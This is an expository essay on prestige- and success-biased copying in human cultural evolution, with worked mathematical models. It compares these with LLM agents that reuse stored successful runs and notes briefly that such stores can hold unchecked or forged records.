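# Prestige-biased copying in people and AI agents that imitate recorded successes

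## Copying successful people and copying successful records

People learn much of what they know by copying others, and they prefer to copy people who visibly do well or whom others look up to. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how skills, beliefs and customs spread and change as people learn from each other, have modelled this preference mathematically since Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published a set of models in 1985. Copying successful people can spread good techniques quickly, but useless or harmful habits can spread with them.

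Some AI agents now work in a similar way. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, carries out a task in steps by running code or operating other software. These agents keep records of past tasks that went well, look up the ones that resemble a new task, and repeat the steps.

Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, give an example of how people copy those who succeed. A young learner who hopes to become a great hunter watches the best hunter in her community. He sets out early in the morning, eats a lot of carrots, says a quick prayer before releasing each arrow, puts charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. Any of these might help, but she cannot tell which, so she copies most or all of them.

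DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the software framework MetaGPT, is in a comparable position. It draws on a lasting collection of past requests and the steps taken on each, as Srivastava and He (2025) describe in *MemoryGraft*. Suppose a user asks it to clean a table of sales figures and fit a forecast. The agent searches the collection for similar requests and finds an old job recorded as a success. It then follows the same steps as in that job, loading the file, dropping every row with a gap in it, rescaling the columns, fitting the model and writing the report. Dropping the incomplete rows may have made the old job work, or the job may have worked in spite of it. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* that a stored run typically has a single label, success or failure, so the record doesn't show which of the many actions caused the outcome.

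### Three grounds for copying

Social learning means acquiring behaviour from others instead of working it out by trial and error. *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Henrich and McElreath, 2003) illustrates the difference with an expedition that set out in 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. On the way back, its leader, Robert Burke, and two companions ran short of food. They tried to trap birds and catch fish, but failed. They had seen local Aboriginal people make bread from nardoo, an aquatic fern, and came to live on it. Nardoo is toxic and hard to digest unless properly processed, and the explorers had not learned how to process it. Burke and one companion died. The other survived because the Yantruwanta, an Aboriginal group, took him in.

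Copying everything a successful person does can be sensible. Henrich and colleagues argue that techniques built up over generations contain parts whose purpose even skilled practitioners do not understand, so a learner who copies only the steps she can explain will tend to do worse than one who copies them all. However, the learner who copies everything also picks up habits that did not contribute to the success.

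Boyd and Richerson distinguished three kinds of bias in how a learner decides what to copy. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2024) explains them with the example of someone watching table tennis who wants to know how to hold the paddle.

She might try the grips she has seen and keep the one that plays better. This is *direct bias*, because she judges the behaviour itself.

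A learner might choose a grip by how common it is, which is called *frequency-dependent bias*. If 60% of players use a certain grip, learners who copied players at random would adopt it 60% of the time. If 80% of learners adopt it, they are conforming, which means they favour the common grip more than random copying would. If only 40% adopt it, they are biased against the common grip.

Or she might copy the grip of whichever player scored more points. This is *indirect bias*, which means copying a trait because of some other visible feature of the person who has it. The points are her *indicator*, the feature she uses to judge role models.

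Direct bias seems the soundest of these policies, but it requires the learner to test each trait separately, and some traits are slow or dangerous to test. Indirect bias avoids this testing, but the learner may copy traits that did not contribute to the role model's success. *Model 4*, a chapter of Alex Mesoudi's tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, gives the example of fans who copy a successful footballer's tattoos, which almost certainly have nothing to do with the footballer's goals. Egozi and Ram mention another risk, which is that a trait that works well for the role model may not fit the rest of what the learner does. A grip that suits the winner's long reach may be wrong for someone with short arms.

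The names of these biases vary between authors. Henrich and McElreath use "content biases" for what Boyd and Richerson call direct biases, and "context biases" for everything that depends on who holds a trait or how many do. The textbook chapter *Biased transmission* classes frequency dependence as a form of indirect bias, whereas Egozi and Ram keep the two separate. Egozi and Ram's usage is clearer for a comparison with agents, because the popularity of a behaviour and the standing of the person who shows it are different pieces of evidence.

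### Success, prestige and dominance

Learners can use almost any feature of a person, including age, wealth and family ties, to decide whom to copy. *Success bias* is the preference for copying people who visibly do well at the task being learned. In *Effects of prestige bias on learners in novel environments*, Atkisson and colleagues (2012) consider someone learning to make arrowheads. Copying the maker whose arrowheads kill the most game may be quicker than surveying the whole group to find out which technique most people use.

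Copying the best hunter's arrowheads works if the learner can tell who the best hunter is, but often she can't. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, note that hunters who go after large, widely scattered animals bring home very uneven catches, and that much of the variation has nothing to do with skill. A learner who goes by a single day's hunting may well pick a lucky hunter over a good one. She can correct the mistake by watching more hunts, but that takes time.

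In *prestige bias*, a learner prefers role models whom others already watch, defer to or copy, and treats that attention as a proxy for the success she cannot observe. This is most useful to newcomers. Henrich and McElreath's examples are children and immigrants, who know little about anyone's real skill but can see at once whom others listen to.

Researchers disagree about which signs of prestige to count. *Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) separates first-order cues, which belong to the person (a job title, certain clothes, a confident manner), from second-order cues, which are how other people treat that person. Egozi and Ram's model uses only a second-order cue, the number of learners who have already copied someone. On either definition, prestige is less direct evidence about the behaviour than success is. A large catch is evidence about the hunter, while a crowd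 around the hunter is evidence about what its members believe. If most of them came because they saw a crowd, its size is weak evidence about hunting.

People also defer to those they fear, so deference does not always point to skill. Henrich and Gil-White, whose *The evolution of prestige* (2001) supplied the theory behind most later work, use *prestige* only for deference that people give freely, and call status that rests on force or the threat of it *dominance*. The distinction matters for learning because people defer freely to someone they judge to have something worth learning, while coerced deference reflects only the consequences of refusing. Henrich and colleagues cite research on university sports teams in which players' rankings for prestige and dominance were uncorrelated. The most prestigious players tended to be kind and even-tempered, and others sought their advice on many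 topics.

Dominance and prestige are harder to tell apart in daily life. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in humans*, describe conditions under which one person has both, and point out that onlookers can mistake signs of dominance for signs of prestige. For example, a newcomer who sees everyone fall silent when a man speaks does not yet know whether they admire or fear him.

### How an agent stores and copies its successes

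A language model produces text in response to a *prompt*, the text it receives as input. Its parameters, the numbers that training has fixed, normally stay the same from one job to the next. An agent that has just finished a task therefore keeps nothing of it unless another part of the system writes something down. The *experience store* serves this purpose: it is a lasting collection of records, each of which pairs a past task with the steps the agent took on it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, and Srivastava and He describe much the same cycle:

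1. The agent receives a task and works through it, while the system logs the steps.
2. Someone or something judges the result.
3. If the result passes, the system saves the task and its steps as a record.
4. When a new task arrives, the system compares it with the tasks in the store and retrieves the records that resemble it most.
5. It places those records in the prompt, as worked examples, together with the new task.
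6. The model reads the examples and produces steps of its own. If the result passes in its turn, it becomes a new record, and later tasks can draw on it.

Everything in the fourth step depends on what counts as resemblance. The system that Srivastava and He describe measures it in two ways. One is a keyword score called BM25, which rewards shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. For the other, a separate program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the system measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Write *q* for the new request and *k* for the number of records that each method may return. The agent then receives

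Retr(*q*) = Retr_lex(*q*) ∪ Retr_vec(*q*),

that is, the *k* best matches by wording together with the *k* best by meaning. A record that scores well on either measure gets in. If the new job passes, the store *M* grows by one record, made up of the request and the trace *R* of steps taken on it: *M* ← *M* ∪ {(*q*, *R*)}.

Agents differ in how many examples they copy from at once. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records received four past cases at a time, a network-security agent received three, and a driving agent received one. Human learners vary too. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, imagine one learner who copies a single hunter's whole routine and another who averages the arrow lengths of the three most successful hunters.

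The model tends to imitate the examples, although nothing in the cycle forces it to. When a new task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output is usually much like the recorded output. Xiong and colleagues call this tendency *experience-following*.

ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory are two early systems of this kind. According to Lee and colleagues, ExpeL keeps a list of free-form rules and reviews the whole list with each successful run, adding, changing or deleting rules, while Agent Workflow Memory turns successful runs into general workflows for reuse. The newer ReasoningBank learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. One format compared in *DuoMem* (2026) gives the agent short scripts that summarise similar past runs, and a richer one adds a complete past run. WikiTrace, which Lee and colleagues introduced in November 2026, links every stored lesson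 to a diagnosis of the run behind it and to the full log, so that the agent can check the evidence when a lesson looks doubtful.

A summary is quicker to read than a full log, but it adds a source of error, because the program that writes it has to infer which steps mattered and under what conditions. Lee and colleagues trace many misleading lessons to wrong inferences of this kind. A summary may leave out the useful third feather and keep the irrelevant carrots, so an agent that follows it can miss a useful step it would have copied from the full log.

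The record can come from another user's work or from another agent. DataInterpreter's store is in a shared location, and later sessions reuse whatever earlier ones left there. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes a trend in which developers package procedures as "skills", files that people can read and edit and that different agents and models can use.

### Matching the parts

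The two kinds of copying line up as follows.

| | Among people | In an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier copies from | A role model, such as the best hunter | A record of a past task |
| Sign that it is worth copying | An indicator: the catch, or the crowd of followers | A success label: a tag, a score, or mere presence in the store |
| What the copier takes over | A trait, such as the early start or the third feather | A procedure: the recorded steps, or a summary of them |
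| Who copies | The learner | The agent at work on a new task |

Human learners use signs of success to rank the people they could copy. In the basic agent cycle, the agent uses the success label only to decide whether to store a record, then retrieves records by their similarity to the new task. It can therefore retrieve a mediocre run on a very similar task instead of an excellent run on a slightly different one.

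An agent that copies records labelled "successful" depends on what the label means, and it can mean several things. In the strongest sense, a result is successful if the environment or a known right answer has confirmed it. Xiong and colleagues count a run of their driving agent as a success when the path it plans stays, on average, within a set distance of the correct one. They add a record to the strictest store they test only if its output matches the known answer. This check stands in for a careful human checker, but most users don't have known answers for the work they give an agent.

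A weaker meaning is that a language model has reviewed and approved the result. The judge may be the agent itself or another model. Xiong and colleagues also test this option, and describe it as broadly applicable and fairly cheap. Its drawback is that a model that missed an error while doing the work may miss it again when checking the result.

In the weakest case, a record is called successful without any supporting evidence. Some stores admit every finished task, so a record looks like a precedent just because it is in the store. Srivastava and He describe stores that keep no *provenance*, meaning no record of where an item came from and who or what produced it. A sound job, a botched job that went unnoticed and a forged record all look the same to an agent retrieving them from such a store. People know whether they have seen a hunter's catch, formed their own opinion of his skill, or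 heard from a stranger that he is the best in the valley. An agent that finds the word "success" on a record may be unable to tell which of these kinds of evidence it has.

Even when the environment has confirmed a success label, the label applies only to the run as a whole. It shows that the run reached its goal, but not whether each step helped, whether a risky step avoided damage only by luck, or whether the same steps would suit the next task.

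Copying successful people helps when the indicator of success reflects what actually works and when learning alone would be harder. Does an agent with a store of records labelled as successes benefit in the same way, by solving tasks it would otherwise fail? People go wrong when they copy useless traits along with useful ones, or when the indicator no longer reflects real success. Does the agent make the same mistakes, especially when nobody has checked the label or somebody has forged it?

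## Mathematical models in which copying the successful pays

In Boyd and Richerson's 1985 model of indirect bias, each learner looks at several role models and gives each a weight that depends on an indicator, such as the size of a hunter's catch. The learner then adopts a weighted average of what the role models do, so a hunter with twice the weight has twice the influence. Egozi and Ram restate the model and also consider learners who copy a single role model, chosen with probability proportional to weight. The population changes by the same amount on average in both cases.

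### The covariance rule

Suppose that a village has four hunters and that learners use each hunter's daily catch as the weight.

| Hunter | Catch (the weight) | Arrow length | Charcoal on face |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70 cm | No |
| B | 2 | 80 cm | No |
| C | 3 | 90 cm | Yes |
| D | 4 | 100 cm | Yes |

The average arrow is 85 cm long. A learner who weights each arrow length by the hunter's catch gets (1 × 70 + 2 × 80 + 3 × 90 + 4 × 100) / 10 = 90 cm, so the next generation's arrows are 5 cm longer.

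Write *x* for the trait, *w* for the weight, and a bar for an average over the role models. The change in the average trait is then

Δ*x̄* = Cov(*w*, *x*) / *w̄*.

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *x*), measures how much the weight and the trait rise and fall together. It equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For the arrows that is 225 − 2.5 × 85 = 12.5, and dividing by the average weight of 2.5 gives the same 5 cm. The rule follows from the arithmetic of weighted averages, so it holds for any trait and any source of weights.

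For a trait that people either have or lack, the rule takes a simpler form. If *p* is the share of role models who have the trait and *w*₁ is their average weight, the share changes by

Δ*p* = *p*(*w*₁ − *w̄*) / *w̄*.

Half the hunters wear charcoal, and their average catch is 3.5, compared with 2.5 for the whole village. The share of charcoal wearers therefore rises by 0.5 × 1 / 2.5 = 0.2, from 50% to 70%, even if charcoal does nothing for hunting. If hunters A and D had worn it instead, the wearers' average catch would have equalled the village's, and the share would have stayed at 50%.

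Likewise, arrows get longer whether long arrows kill more game or good hunters just happen to like them. Over many generations, though, copying the successful favours useful habits on average, because a habit that improves the catch tends to go with large catches in every generation. A useless habit goes with large catches only by coincidence, and that coincidence may reverse in another village or decade. It can still spread widely before then. If learners copy one hunter's whole routine, the charcoal spreads along with the long arrows.

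So far the learners have copied perfectly, which real learners don't. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, use a fuller version known as the Price equation:

*w̄* Δ*x̄* = Cov(*w*, *x*) + E(*w* Δ*x*).

In the last term, Δ*x* is the difference between what a role model has in mind and what the learner takes away, and E is the average. Critics such as the anthropologist Dan Sperber had argued that this term outweighs the first. They held that people rebuild an idea in their own heads instead of copying it, so it shifts towards whichever version is easiest to think.

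Henrich and Boyd illustrate the point with farm contracts in Illinois, almost all of which split the crop equally or two to one in the landowner's favor. Someone who encounters an unusual ratio is likely to remember it as one of these two. In the model, *x* = 0 is the equal split and *x* = 1 is the two-to-one contract, and people with higher values of *x* attract slightly more copiers.

Henrich and Boyd simulated 200 people whose starting beliefs were spread evenly between 0 (the equal split) and 1 (the two-to-one contract). Each act of copying moved a belief halfway to 0 if it was below 0.6 and halfway to 1 if it was above, so most people started on the side of the equal split. Someone at 1 was only 5% more likely to be copied than someone at 0. Beliefs soon piled up at the two ends, and this small advantage then caused the two-to-one contract to spread through the population. A successful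 trait can therefore spread despite inaccurate copying, even when the errors are much larger than the preference for success. In small populations, or with a smaller advantage, everyone could end up at the equal split by chance.

### Copying the whole routine

The covariance rule describes what happens to a population. An individual learner can see that hunter D does well but cannot tell which of D's habits is responsible.

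Suppose that D has five distinctive habits. One adds 3 kg to the daily catch, and each of the other four wastes effort worth 0.2 kg. A learner who copies all five gains 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 kg. If she copies one at random, she has a one-in-five chance of gaining 3 kg and otherwise loses 0.2 kg, for an average gain of 0.44 kg. Each additional habit copied at random adds another 0.44 kg on average, so if copying one is worthwhile, copying all five is better still.

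The case for copying everything is stronger when habits work only in combination. For example, someone who copies only half the steps for processing nardoo may still end up with toxic food.

The argument depends on the routine as a whole doing more good than harm, and D's success is useful evidence that it does. D practises all five habits and still brings home the largest catch. If one of them reduced the catch by 4 kg a day, D would bring home less and fewer people would copy D. This protects learners only from harms that affect the indicator. If charcoal dust damaged the lungs over thirty years, D's catch today would be just as large, and learners would acquire the lung damage along with the skill.

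The learner does not have to copy everything forever. Once she hunts well, she can drop one habit at a time and see whether her catch falls. This experiment is safer for a competent hunter than for a beginner.

### How readily to switch

A single catch or harvest reflects luck as well as skill. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996), the economist Karl Schlag worked out how people should respond when they can see only one result of someone else's performance. The *Journal of Economic Theory* published the final version in 1998.

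In Schlag's model, everyone chooses repeatedly among the same set of actions, and each action pays an uncertain amount between a known minimum *L* and maximum *H*. After each round, each person sees what one other person did and what it paid. Any two people are equally likely to observe each other, and nobody remembers earlier rounds. Schlag looks for rules that never lower the population's expected payoff, however good or bad the various actions turn out to be. "Never switch" qualifies, but it achieves nothing. The best of the qualifying rules has three parts:

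1. Change actions only by copying someone.
2. Never copy a person who did worse than you.
3. Copy a person who did better with a probability proportional to how much better they did.

If you earned *x* and the other person earned a larger amount *y*, you switch with probability (*y* − *x*) / (*H* − *L*).

Copying everyone who does better can spread the worse of two options. Suppose crop yields lie between 0 and 1. A safe crop always yields 0.2, while a risky crop yields 1 in a quarter of seasons and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.25. If a farmer growing the safe crop and a farmer growing the risky one compare harvests, the safe harvest is larger in three-quarters of seasons, so copying the more successful farmer usually means choosing the crop with the lower average yield.

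| Rule | Chance that the safe grower switches | Chance that the risky grower switches | Net movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy anyone who did better | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 towards the safe crop |
| Copy in proportion to the gap | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 0.05 towards the risky crop |

Farmers who copy anyone with a better harvest abandon the risky crop, even though its average yield is higher. It yields less than the other crop in three seasons out of four, and this rule ignores how much more it yields in the fourth. Under the proportional rule, more farmers switch when the gap between harvests is larger. The net movement of 0.05 equals the difference between the crops' average yields, 0.25 − 0.20, because the average gap between two uncertain payoffs always equals the gap between their averages.

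The simpler rule still fails when people observe more than one other person. In a companion paper, *Which one should I imitate?*, Schlag (1996) lets each person observe two others and considers the rule "imitate the best", which means adopting whichever action produced the highest of the three payoffs. With crops like these, the safe crop again gains growers even though it is the worse one. In a trio with two safe growers and one risky grower who all observe each other, an average of 0.75 farmers switch to the safe crop and 0.5 to the risky one. With one safe grower and two risky growers, the averages are about 1.13 and 0.44.

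Large samples can produce the opposite error. Suppose a third crop yields 1 in one season out of ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.1. A learner who looks at ten of its growers has a 65% chance of seeing at least one successful harvest. If she copies the best result she sees, she will usually choose this crop over the safe one, even though the safe one yields twice as much on average. Egozi and Ram report that Takahashi and Ihara found the same effect in a mathematical model, where copying the most successful of several role models helped an inferior behaviour spread if it occasionally produced very good results.

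For people who observe two others, Schlag recommends an adjusted version of the proportional rule. The chance of copying one person still grows with that person's lead over the observer, but it falls as the other person's payoff rises. Seeing one person do badly therefore makes the other more worth copying. With two observations, no rule is best in every situation, but the adjusted rule is the best of those that always do at least as well as the one-observation rule.

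Schlag also shows that when a large population follows the original rule, each action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, much as the share of charcoal wearers did. Biologists use this pattern, called the replicator dynamic, to describe natural selection. With a probability close to one, most people eventually use the best action that anyone was using at the start. Learners who weight hunters by their catch get the same protection against luck, since a catch twice as large counts exactly twice as much.

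The result assumes that people have no memory and can see how well others did. A farmer with twenty years of notes on both crops could compare the averages and would not need to switch at random. Many AI agents' experience stores hold labels that record only success or failure. These labels don't show how much better one outcome was than another, which matters unless success or failure is all that counts. If a harvest above 0.1 counted as a success, the safe crop would succeed every year and the risky crop one year in four, so people who copied successes would move to the worse crop.

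### Deference as a guide for newcomers

In Schlag's model, farmers can see exactly how much the others harvest. Henrich and Gil-White's theory in *The evolution of prestige* is about what people do when they can't observe each other's success so precisely. It is a verbal argument about how human psychology evolved.

Natural selection first favoured the ability to rank role models by skill, because learners who had it and copied the best acquired better skills. However, judging skill takes a long time when results vary as much as a hunter's catches do.

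After choosing whom to copy, a learner has to stay close to that expert for a long time, because a skill like tracking animals takes more than a glance to learn. The expert also has to tolerate the learner's presence. Henrich and Gil-White treat knowledge as a good that experts can exchange for deference. They argue that learners flatter the expert and try to win favour, and in return get to watch.

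Learners will offer more to someone who has more to teach, so the most skilled people attract, on average, what Henrich and Gil-White call "the biggest and most lavish clienteles". Others can then see a ranking of experts in who defers to whom, even though nobody set out to publish one.

A newcomer can decide whom to copy first by seeing whom others defer to. Once enough people show such deference, selection also favours learners who prefer role models who seem generally popular. Henrich and Gil-White predicted from this that prestigious people would have influence outside their own field. A newcomer who follows the crowd knows that others value a prestigious person, but may not know what for.

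A majority can be more reliable than its individual members if they judge independently. Suppose a learner who compares two hunters picks the better one 60% of the time. If eleven learners judge independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time, so a newcomer who joins it does better than any of the eleven did alone, and with less effort. But if the first learner chose and the other ten followed, the crowd is right only 60% of the time, although it looks more convincing because it is unanimous.

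The theory therefore works only if prestige stays correlated with skill. Nakata and colleagues point out that when the correlation is strong, prestige bias amounts to success bias, and useful traits accumulate for the same reasons as they do under success bias. They argue that the early mathematical models, including Boyd and Richerson's, assumed this correlation and were therefore models of copying the successful. To explain how the correlation arises or breaks down, researchers need a model in which prestige grows as people choose whom to copy.

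### Adding popularity to success

Egozi and Ram built such a model. In each generation, *N* learners choose one after another from the *N* members of the previous generation, and each learner can see how many people have already copied each role model. A role model's pull on the next learner is

α × (estimated success) + (1 − α) × (number of earlier copiers).

The probability of choosing a role model is that person's pull divided by everyone's total pull. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much success counts relative to popularity. Egozi and Ram model estimated success with a bell-shaped curve from Boyd and Richerson, which is highest for a role model with the ideal trait and falls as the role model's trait gets further from the ideal.

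Suppose two role models have success values of 1 and 0.5, and success and popularity count equally (α = 0.5). Nobody has copied anyone yet, so popularity adds nothing. The first learner's pull is 0.5 towards the better role model and 0.25 towards the worse, so the learner picks the better one with probability 0.5/0.75 = 2/3.

If the first learner picks the worse role model, that role model's pull rises to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, while the better one's stays at 0.5. The second learner then picks the better role model with probability 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. If the first learner picks the better role model instead, the second also picks them with probability 1 / 1.25 = 0.8.

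Before anyone has chosen, the second learner's chance of picking the better role model is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, which is again 2/3. Egozi and Ram prove that this holds for every later learner too, so the better role model's expected share of copiers stays at 2/3 however many learners there are.

Popularity does change how much the share varies from one group to another. Egozi and Ram show that the process is equivalent to a Pólya urn, a classic probability model in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws strongly affect the outcome because each one changes the odds of all later draws.

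For a large group with the values above, the urn model implies that the worse role model gets a majority of the copiers about 29% of the time. If success gets nine times the weight of popularity, that falls to about 10%. If popularity has no weight, close to two-thirds of learners copy the better role model in nearly every large group. So in this model, a fixed preference for popular people makes the outcome less predictable and does not, on average, help learners find the better role model.

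Egozi and Ram then follow a trait over many generations and find a close parallel with genetics. Natural selection tends to make a useful gene variant more common. Genetic drift changes how common a variant is at random, because some parents have more offspring than others by luck. Drift is stronger in small populations, where one lucky parent makes more of a difference.

Suppose that a fraction *x* of people have the better of two traits, and that someone with the worse trait has only β times as much success value. From one generation to the next, *x* changes on average by approximately

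*x*(1 − *x*)(1 − β),

and the variance of the change, a measure of its random scatter, is approximately

*x*(1 − *x*) / *N*ₑ, where *N*ₑ = α*N* + (1 − α).

Geneticists use the same two formulas for selection and drift. Here, the difference in success, 1 − β, replaces the strength of selection, and *N*ₑ replaces the *effective population size*, the size of an ordinary population that would show the same amount of drift. *N*ₑ shrinks as learners give more weight to popularity, because a few popular people supply most of the next generation's traits.

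The effect can be large. If one person in a group of 1,000 has a trait with a 0.5% advantage in success value, Egozi and Ram's formula gives the following chances that the trait eventually spreads to everyone.

| Weight on success (α) | Effective population size | Chance that the better trait takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | about 500 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | about 101 | 0.16% |
| 0.01 | about 11 | 0.11% |

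A trait with no advantage would have a 0.1% chance of taking over, so a slightly better trait does hardly better than that when learners go almost entirely by popularity. This doesn't change much when the better trait starts out more common. If 100 of the 1,000 people have it at the outset, it takes over more than 63% of the time when only success counts, but about 11% of the time when α is 0.01.

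Other simulations of prestige also show more drift. *Biased transmission* describes a population of 10,000 in which about 50 people have high status and hardly anyone copies the rest. One of two equally good traits takes over within 200 generations, whereas with random copying each stays near half the population. In simulations by Nakata and colleagues, 100 people chose between two equally good traits. When prestige depended on how often others had copied someone, it became concentrated in a few people, and the majority trait sometimes changed almost completely in a single step. Such jumps were less common when ten people had equally high prestige that never changed.

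Under strong prestige bias, a better trait is less likely to take over, but when it does, it takes fewer generations. This speed could help a group that has to adopt a new technique quickly, although a poor technique would spread just as fast if the first few choices happened to favour it.

Popularity is more useful when learners can adjust how far they rely on it. Egozi and Ram ran a version in which each of 200 learners chose the α that would bring the copied trait closest to the ideal. Early learners relied more on success and later ones more on popularity, which makes sense because the first learners have no crowd to consult and later ones can benefit from their judgements. The average error fell to 0.046, compared with more than 0.74 when everyone used the same fixed weight. But this result is an upper limit on what real learners could achieve, because finding the best α requires knowing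 how far each role model's trait is from the ideal, and people rely on prestige when they don't know that.

### When the models favour copying

The models favour copying successful or popular people under these conditions:

- **The indicator goes with what works.** People who have the useful trait must, on average, carry more weight than people who lack it. A forged indicator can break this link.
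- **Somebody already has a good solution.** Copying spreads the best action in use but does not invent a better one, so some people still have to experiment.
- **Learning alone is costly.** If a learner can test each habit cheaply and safely, she has less reason to take someone else's success as a guide.
- **The learner faces the same task as the role model.** Schlag's result assumes that an action has the same odds for everyone who tries it.
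- **The whole routine does more good than harm.** Any serious harm also has to show up in the indicator, or learners will copy it unawares.
- **Learners allow for luck.** They can respond to the size of a success, as in Schlag's rule, or average over many results.
- **Enough earlier learners judged for themselves.** A crowd of people who followed each other adds little information.
- **Success counts for enough relative to popularity.** Otherwise chance decides which traits spread, especially when the better trait has only a small advantage.

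## Models in which copying the successful misleads

Copying successful people can spread bad habits even when nobody is dishonest. A learner may copy the wrong part of a successful routine, admire the wrong quality, adopt an outdated technique, or mistake luck for skill. If someone also fakes the signs of success, the damage depends largely on how easy those signs are to fake.

### Useless habits that travel with success

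In the village of four hunters, the share who wear charcoal rose from 50% to 70% in one generation because the two best hunters, C and D, happened to wear it. Suppose that each learner copies one hunter's whole routine and then gets the same catch as that hunter. C's and D's routines still bring in more than the other two, so the share rises to 83% and then 91% over the next two generations, even though charcoal has no effect on the catch. Geneticists call the same pattern hitchhiking when a useless gene variant spreads because it sits close to a useful one.

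Learners can break the link between arrows and face paint by copying different habits from different people. If they independently choose one role model for arrows and another for face paint, judging both by their catch, charcoal still reaches 70% in the first generation. But charcoal wearers in that generation don't have longer arrows than anyone else, so their catches are no larger and the share stays at about 70%. Mixing role models also breaks up habits that work only in combination, such as the steps for processing nardoo.

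A harmful habit can also spread if the harm, like the lung damage from charcoal dust, doesn't affect the indicator of success. The blog post *Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes an example from Richerson and Boyd's 2004 book *Not by Genes Alone*. People who delay marriage and children to study and build a career are more likely to get well-paid, high-status jobs. Because high-status people have more influence on what others believe, the beliefs that helped them succeed become more common, and families get smaller. Having fewer children greatly reduces evolutionary fitness, but this hardly slows the spread, because most people who copy a successful professional are not that person's children.

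Richerson and Boyd suggest that prestige-biased copying helps explain falling birth rates. They point to the Amish and the Hutterites, who are fairly wealthy but still have large families, and whose religious customs limit copying from outsiders. Those communities differ from their neighbours in many other ways, so the contrast is only weak evidence for the theory.

### Runaway prestige

In these examples the indicator still measures something useful, such as the catch. In chapter 8 of their 1985 book, Boyd and Richerson described a process in which the indicator itself becomes misleading. They took the idea from a theory about animals' mating preferences, which *Darwin Versus Wallace* summarises. If some females prefer males with a conspicuous ornament, their offspring tend to inherit both the ornament and the preference. The two become correlated, and each makes the other more common until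 the ornament reduces its owners' survival too much. The peacock's tail is the usual example.

People can copy both a habit and a standard for whom to admire from the same role model. Suppose good hunters at first wear slightly more feathers than bad ones, so learners treat feathers as a sign of skill. Learners who admire feathers choose heavily feathered role models, and copy both their feathers and their admiration for feathers.

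A simplified version with invented numbers shows when this gets out of hand. Let *x̄* be the average number of feathers that people wear and *ȳ* the average number that they most admire. In each generation, the number worn moves a fraction *k* of the way towards the number admired:

Δ*x̄* = *k*(*ȳ* − *x̄*).

People who wear more feathers also tend to admire more. If they admire *r* more feathers for each extra one they wear, the standard moves as well:

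Δ*ȳ* = *r* Δ*x̄*.

With *k* = 0.5, and people who start out wearing three feathers and admiring four, the averages develop as follows.

| Generation | Worn / admired if *r* = 0.5 | Worn / admired if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| 10 | 4.9 / 4.9 | 11 / 14 |
| 20 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 32 / 38 |

When *r* is below 1, the number worn catches up with the number admired and both settle at five. When *r* is above 1, the number admired rises faster than people can match it, and the gap grows by 10% each generation.

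A hunter wearing thirty-two feathers would presumably scare off the game. But a smaller catch would stop the process only if learners still judged hunters by their catch, and by then they may be judging them by their feathers. Nakata and colleagues describe a model by Ihara in which people seek prestige in ways that leave them with fewer children. The behaviour still spreads as long as it is associated with high status.

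Runaway prestige arises only under certain conditions. Nakahashi (2017), in *Cultural sexual selection in monogamous human populations*, modelled mating preferences that bring no benefit. These preferences evolved only if people had either a strong aversion to or a high tolerance of those who had failed to find a mate. They evolved more easily when people learned the preference or the preferred trait from others than when they inherited it genetically.

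A similar loop could develop in an agent's experience store if the language model that judges new runs uses stored successes as examples of good work. If the early successes happened to include long, confident reports, the agent would write more reports like them, and the judge would increasingly treat length and confidence as signs of good work.

### When too few people explore

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that a population with copiers in it need not do better than one without, even though learning by trial and error is often riskier than copying. *Model 18*, another chapter of Mesoudi's tutorial, gives the example of wild mushrooms, which are safer to choose by watching what a healthy neighbour eats than by tasting them.

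Rogers imagined a species called the snerdwump. Its environment is in one of two states, and each state has one suitable behaviour. A snerdwump's fitness, a measure of how well it survives and reproduces, is *w* + *b* if its behaviour suits the current state and *w* − *b* if it doesn't. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability *u*, after which both states are equally likely.

Some snerdwumps are individual learners. They always find the suitable behaviour, but the effort costs them a fraction *c* of the benefit, so their fitness is

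*w* + *b*(1 − *c*).

The others copy a random member of the previous generation at no cost. That role model may have copied someone too, so the information can be many generations old. If a share *p* of the population copies, the probability that someone worked out the behaviour exactly τ generations ago is *p*^(τ−1)(1 − *p*). The probability that no disturbance has happened since is (1 − *u*)^τ. After a disturbance, old information is no better than a guess and adds nothing on average. Summing over all values of τ gives a copier's fitness:

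*w* + *b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

Take *w* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.1.

| Share who copy | Fitness of a copier | Fitness of an individual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.90 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| 89% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 99% | 1.08 | 1.50 |

While copiers are rare, they do better than individual learners because they get fresh information without the effort of learning it themselves. Natural selection therefore makes them more common, and their information gets older. The process stops when 89% of the population copies. At that point everyone has a fitness of 1.5, the same as if nobody copied. Only 78% of snerdwumps now behave suitably, compared with 100% in a population of individual learners, but the effort copiers save makes up for their mistakes.

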